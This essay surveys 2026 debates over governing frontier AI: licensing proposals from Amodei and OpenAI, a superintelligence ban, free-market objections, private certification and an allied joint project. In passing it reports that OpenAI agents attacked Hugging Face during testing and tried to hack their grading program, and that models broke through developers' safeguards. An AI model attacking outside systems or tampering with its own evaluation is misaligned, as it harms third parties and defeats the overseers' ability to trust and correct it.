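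Liability is a weaker deterrent for AI developers than for car makers. A car maker takes care over its brakes because it can foresee a crash, and because a court can trace the crash to the brakes and make the company pay. If terrorists used a leaked model to start an epidemic, victims might struggle to prove that the developer should have foreseen it, and no company could pay for the damage. Anderljung and colleagues add that intent is easier to prove against someone who builds a narrow model for designing poisons than against the maker of a general-purpose one. Officials who check a model before release can still stop it. But thieves can steal the weights before then, so Anderljung and colleagues want regulation to begin during development.

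The paper's recommendation is milder than this argument might suggest. Anderljung and colleagues want safety standards, reporting rules that let officials see what companies are building, and a way to enforce the standards, such as licensing or an agency that punishes violations. They would license release and "potentially" development, and they worry about regulating too heavily as well as too slowly. They thought the models of 2023 did not yet appear to pose severe risks to public safety.

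### Amodei's five principles

In June 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called for binding rules on AI companies, including his own, in place of voluntary disclosure. *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (Turan, 2026) quotes his argument that frontier models, like aircraft, should undergo technical tests, and that the government should block or reverse the release of any that fail. According to a Greek news report, *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (InfoCom, 2026), he limited this power to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also asked for guarantees against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

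Two days after he published the essay, the government issued an order cutting off foreign access to two Anthropic models. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) cites the order as further evidence that the country needed a stable regulatory system.

Another event that summer persuaded Amodei that a check at release would come too late. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to hack the program that was grading them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. The attack happened during OpenAI's testing, so a law that applied only to sales would not have covered it. He also worried about recursive self-improvement,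 the use of AI systems to build their more capable successors, which also happens inside companies.

His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, outlines a law with five principles that would apply to companies with models at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese news report, and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion article, agree closely on what the principles contain.

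The first principle is compulsory risk assessment. A company would have to assess a new frontier model before training it, before using it internally, and before releasing it. It would have to disclose serious incidents publicly, but could share the most sensitive material only with regulators and independent evaluators.

The second is compulsory testing by government agencies or private testers that the government licenses. They would look for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security, and would stage attacks on the company's defences to see whether they could steal its weights or research secrets. If the tests revealed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release, further training or the company's internal use of the model, but it would have to follow a defined administrative process.

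Under the third principle, evaluators would work inside every frontier company with roughly the same access as an employee. They could be officials or licensed private organisations. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

The fourth is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve future frontier models, so that human researchers have time to study it. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and the agency could lengthen it substantially. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Work on security and on alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers intend, would probably be exempt.

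The fifth principle gives the agency a broader veto than the second does. The agency would set capability thresholds, each with its own safety and security requirements, and would block any model that crossed a threshold without meeting that threshold's requirements. It would not have to show that the model was about to cause harm. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. He suggests that the agency be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models.

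Amodei would keep liability too. He argues, in passages quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in his newsletter thezvi, that obeying the new law should not protect a company that failed to take reasonable care, and that states should mostly be free to pass stricter safety laws. Mowshowitz agrees with both points but asks who would judge the risk assessments, since a determined company could probably treat them as paperwork. He also reports that AI companies have already given embedded evaluators less access than a full employee has, partly to protect their intellectual property.

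The principles are also much stronger than the legislation Anthropic has supported. Common Dreams (2026) reports that Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, likes many of the proposals but says Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. He says it would override some state laws and let the government block a model only when it posed an imminent catastrophic danger. Amodei has promised to make his principles one of his main priorities, and Anthropic can show this better by backing a bill that contains them than by publishing another essay.

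### How OpenAI's proposals differ

OpenAI has published two proposals, and neither clearly gives officials a veto. Its federal blueprint from June, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and equipment. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not block the release, which would remain the developer's decision. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

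This arrangement relies on companies wanting to avoid embarrassment. A company that released a model against CAISI's published advice would have to defend itself to customers, journalists and perhaps a jury, since OpenAI opposes blanket protection from liability. That might well restrain a company that cares about its reputation, but it would do little to stop one that thought it was about to lose the race, which is when a veto matters most. OpenAI is cautious for practical reasons. CAISI's job would be difficult, and a slow agency with a veto could delay harmless models for months.

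The blueprint does cover some activity before release. Certified outside assessors would periodically examine how companies use and protect their strongest models internally, and how far they have gone towards recursive self-improvement. The results would go to CAISI to inform policy. OpenAI wants the federal law to replace state laws on the same frontier risks, whereas Amodei wants it to set a minimum standard.

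In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's five principles, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, go further in one respect. They want a limit on how much smarter than people AI may become, which society could raise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They also think developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The criteria for the first threshold would concern monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing. Altman called the limit a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

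| | Amodei, November 2026 | OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | Altman and Brockman, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers review | Training, internal use or release of a frontier model | Public release of one of the most capable models | Reaching a capability threshold |
| Who decides | A government agency | The developer, after CAISI's advice | They name no one |
| What a company can appeal | An order to stop, through an administrative process | There is no order to appeal | They describe no appeal |

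The last row matters because a regulator with a veto will sometimes be wrong. If Congress created the veto and said nothing about appeals, the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act, would normally let a company ask a federal court to review a final order, and the court could overturn the order if it was arbitrary. But judges tend to defer to agencies on technical findings, and a lawsuit can easily outlast a model's commercial life.

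The thresholds in Altman and Brockman's memo would amount to licensing if a regulator judged whether the safeguards were sufficient. If the companies judged this among themselves, the thresholds would be an industry code, which any member could leave.

### One model's path through the process

An imaginary model, Heron, shows how Amodei's principles might work together. The dates and test results below are invented, and a real statute would have to fill in many details.

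In January 2028 a company plans to train Heron, a model it expects to be much more capable than its current one. It sends the agency a risk assessment that covers Heron's likely abilities and the protection of its weights. The agency raises no objection, and training begins. Evaluators embedded in the company watch the work.

Training ends on 1 June. The company assesses Heron again before using it internally. Licensed testers also examine it and find that it can break into well-defended corporate networks without human help, which puts it above the agency's threshold for cyber capability. The weights of models above that threshold must be very hard for a foreign intelligence service to steal. The testers stage a theft and reach Heron's weights in four days.

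The agency tells the company it intends to block Heron. The company replies that the testers started with a password no outsider would have. The agency answers that a bribed employee would have one, and orders the company to stop using Heron except to repair its own security. The company could sue, but it would rather fix the problem. It moves the weights to a more restricted cluster of computers and passes a second test on 10 July. The agency lifts the order, and customers get access a few days later.

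The company's own researchers must still wait until 31 July, 60 days after the end of training, before using Heron to build its successor. On 20 July an evaluator discovers that one team has been using Heron to improve the successor's training code and calling it safety research. The agency extends the wait to 90 days, until 30 August.

The evaluator's discovery is important to the design. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that in Anthropic's voluntary 14-day version of the wait, Anthropic alone draws the line between capabilities work and safety work. A statute could give that job to evaluators instead, but they would need to see enough of the company's research to notice when a team crossed the line.

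Under OpenAI's blueprint, Heron's developer could have used it internally without an evaluation. CAISI would have examined Heron before release and recommended repairs, but the developer could have released it anyway. The developer might have faced penalties under the blueprint's separate rules on protecting weights.

The wait may also slow progress less than its length suggests. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the rule into a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the best model they already have, which is only slightly worse. In September Amodei had hoped slowing down might gain an extra year or two. The figures depend on one forecast of how AI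 research will speed up, but the reason the delays are short is fairly general. A delay of a year or more would probably require much longer waits or use of the fifth principle, under which an agency can hold a model back until its safeguards are good enough.

### What binding law already allows

The strongest powers now in force in a democracy belong to the European Commission, which has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself and demand access to it. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a risk to the EU as a whole, Article 93 lets the Commission ask the developer to reduce the risk. The same article also lets it ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

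A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

These powers fall short of licensing in two ways. A developer does not need the Commission's approval before it puts a model on the European market, so officials may be examining a model that customers already use. The act also deals mainly with models that companies place on the market, so it gives the Commission little power over an American company that uses an unreleased model in California to design the next one.

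American state laws depend more on disclosure. OpenAI's blueprint treats California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the basis of an emerging consensus. It lists the duties that a federal law should take from that consensus:

- Assess severe risks and reduce them.
- Publish a safety framework and reports on how the company follows it.
- Hire an independent auditor every year.
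- Report critical safety incidents.
- Protect unreleased weights from thieves and disloyal staff.
- Protect employees who report dangers.

The statutes differ in detail, but nothing on this list requires a developer to wait for permission. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said large developers would have to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours and could face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Such fines would be negligible for companies worth more than a trillion dollars. The reports may matter more, because prosecutors and injured people could use them to show what a company knew.

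Licensing by statute would be new in the United States, but some of the groundwork exists. Officials in three states will soon receive much of the information a licensing agency would need, and Europe has a regulator that can order a model off the market. Congress would have to add the power to block a model before release and to regulate models that companies keep for internal use.

### Where to draw the line

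A licensing law has to say which models need a licence. The usual first filter is the computing power used in training, measured in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. A common estimate multiplies the number of weights by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 500 billion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about

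6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, so this model would face the strictest European duties. It would fall below the 10²⁶ threshold that California and New York use.

Such thresholds soon become outdated. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues cited estimates that 10²⁶ operations might be more than any training run had used up to then. Hot Air puts today's frontier models at about 10²⁷, and complains that sample legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress sets the threshold at 10²⁵, or 1 per cent of that. Hot Air cites this as evidence for the familiar charge that licensing protects established companies from smaller rivals. The claim about the draft comes from a hostile source, but the worry about low thresholds is reasonable. A high threshold can miss capable models, because better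 data and methods let developers match existing models with less computing power.

Proponents answer that computing power should only determine which models are examined. Anderljung and colleagues would cover models that could have dangerous abilities, because it may be too late to act once anyone has proved that a model has them. They admit that their definition is too imprecise for a regulator to use. Amodei would leave the thresholds to an expert agency, which can revise them faster than Congress can amend a statute.

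Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Before each token, a model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the tokens that really came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that gave each correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model might give each a probability of one half, which would lower its perplexity to 2. Perplexity is attractive to a regulator because it is a single number that tends to fall as models become more capable.

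Perplexity scores are comparable only if every company uses the same text, divides it into tokens in the same way and keeps it out of the training data. The scores can also miss the changes that worry regulators most. Additional training or a set of hacking tools can make a model much better at breaking into computers without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Altman and Brockman would sensibly use other evaluations alongside perplexity, but that brings back the problem of deciding what they should measure.

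The waiting period has a similar problem. It applies to a "significantly more capable" model, so a company might divide one large advance into several small ones and claim that none was significant. A regulator could compare each version with the last one it examined, rather than with the one just before it. OpenAI's blueprint also calls for clear rules on when a new version needs another evaluation.

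Even a well-chosen threshold depends on tests that are sometimes wrong. Suppose 5 of every 100 frontier models are too dangerous to release, and the tests catch 90 per cent of the dangerous ones but wrongly flag 10 per cent of the safe ones. The agency would then license one in ten of the dangerous models. On average, it would block 4.5 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones, so about two thirds of its refusals would be errors. Someone who fears a catastrophe might accept that many wrongful refusals, but they make a quick second test or appeal essential.

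The strongest reason to doubt that licensing can work comes from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project. Common Dreams reports their argument that case-by-case regulation will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model may become. Companies would then carry on much as before, but with official approval. The fifth principle partly answers this objection by letting an agency refuse a model without proving that it is dangerous. But the agency would still have to judge whether the safeguards were adequate, and nobody yet knows how to do that with confidence for the most capable models.

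### Prohibition instead of permission

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would take that judgement away from the agency. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations were in place. Unlike Sanders's bill on public shares, it would apply regardless of who owned the technology.

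According to Common Dreams, they introduced the bill after advanced models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had broken through their developers' safeguards. Casar supports the ban because he believes humans would be unable to control such systems. Sanders compares AI development to driving towards a cliff and argues that slowing down is not enough. If he is right, a 60-day wait before each new model would only delay the disaster. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit group concerned with AI safety, similarly argues that Amodei's plan would still let AI progress accelerate dramatically.

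Amodei thinks a pause is both infeasible and undesirable. He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely, though Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) disputes the safety claim on behalf of the AI Futures Project. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that America's lead over China is much too short to allow this without an international agreement. He would pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as the competition allowed.

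Under a ban on superintelligence, regulators would not need to certify such a system as safe, but they would still have to recognise one. Computers have surpassed people at chess for decades, and frontier models now do better than most people at many kinds of intellectual work. The ban might apply too late if a system had to surpass people at everything, but it would cover pocket calculators if any one ability were enough. Regulators would have to choose a set of abilities and a way of testing them, much as they would under licensing.

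But the two laws would treat a careful developer differently. Under Amodei's plan, a company that wanted to build a superintelligence could go ahead once it had satisfied the agency. Altman and Brockman's limit would stop it until society agreed to raise the limit. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the company could not get permission, however good its safeguards, unless Congress repealed the ban.

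## The case against strong government control

Licensing and prohibition both let officials decide which AI models may exist. Opponents of strong control think officials would decide badly and that the largest companies would soon have too much influence over those officials. They also fear that a government able to block a model could influence what the model tells people. Most accept that AI can do harm but would rather address it through lawsuits, disclosure, ordinary criminal law and private standards bodies.

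### Innovation and liberty

Adam Thierer makes the broad case in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He observes that every major information technology eventually attracts calls for central control in the name of safety, security or jobs. The American government licensed broadcasting and telephone companies and controlled prices and entry, which Thierer says produced protected monopolies and stagnant markets. Internet companies, by contrast, could mostly launch products without government permission, and American firms came to lead the world.

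Thierer explains the difference by arguing that nobody, including officials, can know in advance which ideas will work. In a market, many firms try different ideas and most fail, which shows which ideas work. An official who approves products has to guess. Thierer mainly opposes public ownership, including small stakes, but he expects licensing and compliance rules to favour existing firms and methods too.

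This history is suggestive, but it cannot show what would have happened under other rules. AEI's *On AI's 70th Birthday, a Warning About Excessive Regulation*, which raises the same worry as Thierer, notes that antitrust settlements in 1956 made AT&T license its patents and IBM offer its machines for sale, but concedes that nobody can know whether the settlements slowed the development of AI. Light regulation also does not guarantee competition. Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell* points out that a handful of platforms came to dominate search, social media and mobile operating systems on the open internet.

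The liberty objection is that government control could restrict what people may read and say. A chatbot answers questions about politics, history and medicine, so permission to release one is more like a licence to publish than a licence to sell a drug. Thierer cites as a warning the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American broadcasters in the "public interest". Its chairman, Brendan Carr, has threatened to revoke licences over coverage of the Iran war and comedians' remarks about President Trump.

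David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI czar until March 2026, expects something similar for AI. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) quotes him predicting that a federal AI department would review frontier models and send developers notes to address before release. He thinks the notes would soon cover misinformation as well as weapons.

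The risk of censorship depends heavily on the wording of the law. An agency that may block a model only over biological weapons or cyberattacks has less room to censor than one that may block a model in the public interest. Senate negotiators have also discussed letting companies challenge a block in federal court. But narrow wording does little to prevent informal pressure, because a company that needs approval for its next model has a strong reason to go along with an informal request. Sacks does not oppose every use of state power over models, since he defended the June order against two Anthropic models the day after the government issued it.

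### How regulatory capture works

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. It can happen without bribery or even bad faith. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) traces it largely to a gap in knowledge.

Suppose Congress tells a new agency to decide which frontier models are safe. Only a few companies have trained such models, so their staff know best which tests are informative, and the agency has to ask them. The companies answer honestly and describe the tests they already run. When the agency publishes draft rules, the companies' lawyers and researchers send detailed comments, while a start-up with 20 employees probably sends nothing.

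The final rules therefore fit the large companies' methods. They might require an internal testing team, a secure computing cluster and a long annual report, all of which the large companies already have. A newcomer must pay for these before it can sell anything, even if it has found a cheaper way to make a model safe. Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz describes much the same process in the firm's *Catching up on the current moment*, in which the biggest laboratories devise the benchmarks, a regulator approves them, and start-ups cannot compete. His firm invests in start-ups, so it has an interest in the outcome.

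The agency may also come to depend on the companies' success. Thierer quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance gradually identifies the public interest with that of the existing firms. President Carter later put Kahn in charge of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airline fares and routes. Kahn concluded that capture was too entrenched to reform and helped abolish the board.

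This is a good example of capture but a weaker argument against safety tests. The board protected airlines directly by keeping rivals off their routes. The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft as safe and which Amodei wants to imitate, survived the reform. A safety regulator can still protect established firms, but mostly through the cost of complying with its rules.

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Ball is less suspicious of the industry and says technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. Anthropic's motives matter less than Sacks suggests, because even a sincere company would recommend its own tests.

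Ball also worries that outsiders could capture a regulator. AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, and a single powerful regulator would give them one place to lobby. He cites a Nevada bill that would require licensed professionals to review AI output that competes with their work. He thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly.

### Small developers and open weights

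Sacks's economic argument is that much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If compliance cost every covered developer $10 million a year, it would take half the revenue of a start-up that earned $20 million, but only about 0.015 per cent of Anthropic's, which was running at about $65 billion a year in August 2026.

Good figures for the cost of government control are scarce. The Fortune commentary *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) cites industry estimates that compliance adds about 17 per cent to the cost of AI systems. It also says that California's privacy and cybersecurity rules cost a small business nearly $16,000 a year. But the article is about differing state rules on matters such as hiring software, and $16,000 would be a very small expense for a company that trains large models.

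A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 7 million hours to reach 10²⁵ operations, the threshold at which Anthropic's draft bill would apply. At $2 an hour, a run of that size would cost about $14 million, which is more than most start-ups could afford but within reach of a well-funded one. If the price halved every two years, the same run would cost $3.5 million four years later. Sacks is therefore probably right that a fixed threshold would eventually cover small companies.

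Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to favour smaller competitors. He says many of the rules it supports exempt companies with low revenue or training budgets, or cover only the most advanced models (Jeremy Kahn, *David Sacks Says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, 2026). *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that Sacks has accepted some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. Setting a higher threshold and requiring the agency to keep raising it would meet much of this objection.

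It would not meet Sacks's objection to delay. He compares an approval agency to the DMV, the state offices that issue American driving licences and are notorious for their queues. He thinks models would wait in line while China, without the same constraints, moved ahead. Jeremy Kahn answers that China already has stricter rules on labelling AI-generated content, and that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules. The restaurants show that safety regulation and competition can coexist, but a kitchen inspection takes hours, and nobody knows how long a good inspection of a frontier model would take.

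A rule requiring developers to monitor users or stop them from removing safeguards would amount to a ban on open-weight models, because developers can do neither after publishing the weights. Townhall's *Big AI's Regulatory Push Has a Second Target* (2026), a conservative opinion article, argues more broadly that open development cannot survive a central gatekeeper. This goes too far, because a developer could submit its model for testing and then publish the weights.

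An American ban would also leave foreign models available. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which comes close to the leading American models, according to Engine's *Predicable, consistent policy and open source key to startup competitiveness*. Start-ups that could no longer get American open weights might build on Chinese ones instead.

### Liability, disclosure and criminal law

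Sacks would rely on product liability and the market, since a company that released a dangerous product would have to compensate its victims and would lose customers. In September 2026 he argued that companies worried about the pace of AI could slow down without asking for an approval agency in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Under Europe's strict liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, victims need not prove carelessness.

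Andreessen Horowitz would regulate harmful uses of AI rather than research and development, and would require some disclosure by developers, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*. Fraud committed with an AI system is already illegal, and the authorities can prosecute whoever commits it. Thierer similarly prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

Ball supports enforcing existing law but does not think it is enough. If criminals used AI agents to commit 10,000 frauds in a day, the police would have to pursue every case, while the developer would have little duty to prevent the next one. He also doubts that courts should make developers pay for what their customers do. A fraud victim cannot sue the telephone company, and intelligence has far more uses than a telephone. Lawyers would tend to sue the richest company involved, whether or not it was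 most at fault. Roughly half the money awarded in American injury cases is spent on legal fees and other costs.

Liability is a particular problem for open-weight developers. Ball points out that a developer can always take more precautions with a closed model, so courts could hold open-weight developers liable however careful they had been. Liability, Sacks's preferred remedy, might therefore hurt them more than a single test before release would.

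### How private governance would work

Ball proposes that the government license private regulators, which AI companies could choose to join. Congress or a state legislature would set up a commission of agency heads and outside experts. The commission would license several private bodies that had the technical ability to assess AI companies and could show they were independent of the industry. It would check these bodies periodically but would have no broad power to write rules.

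Each private body would publish its own safety and security standards. An AI company could apply to any of these bodies, or to none. A body would certify companies that met its standards, audit them every year and withdraw the certificate of any company that stopped complying.

In return for joining, the company would be protected from tort claims, meaning civil lawsuits for injury or loss, over its customers' misuse of its models. If a criminal used a certified company's model to empty 2,000 bank accounts, the victims could sue the criminal, but they normally could not sue the company unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection would not cover harm from the company's own use of a model, so OpenAI would probably have remained exposed to claims over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face.

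Companies might choose the most lenient certifying body. Ball's safeguard is that the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, and every company that body had certified would then lose its protection from lawsuits. A careful company would therefore have a reason to avoid a body that also certified careless ones. But if one body certified most of the industry, revoking its licence would expose nearly every frontier company to lawsuits at once. Companies would know that the commission might hesitate to do this.

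Ball thinks private bodies would hire staff and adopt new technology faster than an agency would, and that competition would limit their costs. He notes that the bureau that enforces America's chip export controls has old computer systems and too little money, although both parties support its work. The obvious drawbacks of his scheme are that some victims would go without compensation and that the most reckless developer could decline to join and risk being sued. He suggests lawmakers could weaken developers' legal protection for the largest harms, for example those above $500 million in property damage.

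Amodei and Sacks both object to arrangements like Ball's. Amodei does not want compliance to protect a company from liability, but that protection is the main reason to join Ball's scheme. Sacks distrusts even voluntary bodies. In August he attacked a proposed "FINRA for AI", modelled on the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) reports his fear that voluntary standards would become compulsory and disadvantage open models. Ball limits the commission's powers to prevent this kind of growth, but a later Congress could expand them.

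### Whether liability and voluntary restraint are enough

Liability only weakly deters a company that could not pay for the damage it caused. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is considering a release that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is only $10 billion. They would refuse to spend $20 billion on a precaution that removed the risk, even though its benefit to society would be five times its cost.

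The gap is wider for small companies. A start-up worth $100 million would expect to lose only $1 million from the same gamble. Exempting small developers is therefore safe only while they cannot build the most dangerous models. Compulsory insurance would help with medium-sized harms, but no insurer could pay out $10 trillion.

The dispute over liability is largely about how likely such catastrophes are, and someone who thinks them very unlikely can reasonably prefer liability. Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

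The companies' own statements also count against relying on voluntary restraint. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, it warned that without the law, competition could give laboratories growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. It now says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that disclosure alone is no longer enough. Amodei has since written, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes approvingly, that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

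Sacks can point out that Anthropic slowed down without a law, delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. But Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waited much longer on its own could lose its place at the frontier. These statements come from people who want regulation and might gain from it, but the incentive they describe would exist whatever their motives.

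### Critics who want public enforcement

Some of Anthropic's critics share Sacks's suspicion of company-designed rules but want a more active government. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) is a response to Amodei's first essay on pacing. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but says that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them if they got in its way.

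Karpf's best argument is that evaluators working inside AI companies would struggle to stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of that, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company they are supposed to check. If they earn as much as the company's staff, the money will probably come from funders with a deep interest in the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. He says bank supervisors can do their job because the government requires their presence and can impose severe fines.

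Amodei's second essay partly addresses this problem by making embedded evaluators compulsory, but it does not specify who would pay them. Ball's private regulators would have the same problem. He suggests requiring their staff to sell any shares in AI companies and limiting how many may come from the industry. These measures would reduce conflicts of interest but not the difference in pay.

Karpf agrees with Sacks that AI companies should not design their own regulation and should be liable for harm. But while Sacks and Thierer would give the government less power over AI, so that companies have less to capture, Karpf would have public agencies write and enforce the rules. He endorses a call by Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, for the commission to enforce the law against AI companies much more aggressively. Thierer credits America's success to the unregulated race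 for customers and investment, but Karpf thinks that race is likely to lead to the worst possible outcomes.

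## The case for sharing control among states

Licensing and nationalisation would both leave the final say over American models with the American government, and critics of these policies would mostly leave it with American companies and courts. People in other countries would be affected by decisions they had no part in. Some writers therefore want several governments to share control.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), a Cambridge paper, makes the fullest argument for sharing control among states. Its title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Belfield worries about how rivals would react to a project run by one state. A rival that expected to lose the race could accept the winner's dominance, negotiate, or threaten anything from sanctions to military strikes. He thinks a joint project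 would frighten rivals less, because no leader could use it for a surprise attack without persuading the allies and companies involved. The same need for agreement would make it harder for a leader to turn the system against his own citizens.

Belfield compares private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He ranks the allied project first on five (including legitimacy, safety and peacefulness), second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and the one for peacefulness is doubtful because the allied project would exclude China. Chinese leaders may see little difference between a powerful AI that the United States controls alone and one that it controls with help from Britain and Japan.

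### A joint project among allies

Belfield's project would be a partnership between the US government, allied democracies, and the leading AI and chip companies. It would grow in five phases:

1. The members agree on funding and a location, and order the next generation of chips in advance.
2. They build a computing cluster and train one frontier model, with strict tests before, during and after training.
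3. If this goes well, they pay for a larger cluster and a better model, and face the same decision again every year or two.
4. The project absorbs its competitors. Chip makers sell their newest chips to it first, and perhaps only to it, so nobody outside can train at the frontier.
5. The project negotiates monitoring agreements with adversaries, which remain outside.

The members could decide by consensus, which would let any of them block the use of a model. If each had one vote, the United States could lose by eight votes to one in a project with nine members. Votes could also depend partly on contributions, as at the World Bank. Belfield expects the United States to avoid all of these and make the decisions itself, only notifying or consulting the others. An ally's main power would be to leave and take its money, chip-making equipment or staff with it.

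Control over use would also depend on where the finished model runs. The project could cut off any member if it served them all from central computers. If it instead sent the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country, an ally could probably keep using the model after a quarrel. Belfield allows for either arrangement. Allies that fear another order like the one against Anthropic's models in June 2026 should probably care more about this choice than about voting rules.

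Future chips might also block a training run until every member had approved it with a cryptographic signature, which Belfield calls "akin to distributing a veto". This would give allies a say over new models, but it would not stop Washington from running an existing model on ordinary chips.

Members would give up rival projects in return for access to the shared models and some of the benefits. Belfield compares this to the F-35 fighter programme, which places allies in three tiers based partly on how much they pay. An ally's tier affects how much technology it receives, which contracts it can bid for and how early it gets access. The Manhattan Project is a less encouraging precedent, because Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists but the United States denied them the bomb after the war.

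A member could cheat by training a secret model or by misusing the shared one. Training a frontier model would be hard to hide, because it would need a very large supply of chips that the joint project would also be trying to buy. Misuse of the shared model would be harder to detect. Belfield wants an international agency to watch the licensed bodies for copying and dangerous retraining, but a copied file is much easier to hide than a data centre.

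### Common rules without a common project

Allies could instead keep their separate projects and agree on who may have access to what. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, a 2026 paper from a transatlantic policy institute, proposes a coalition of the states that together hold the essential parts of the AI supply chain. They would agree on safety requirements, export controls and standards for access to models. The paper suggests starting with a working group of American and European officials, linked to a planned US-EU agreement on cybersecurity.

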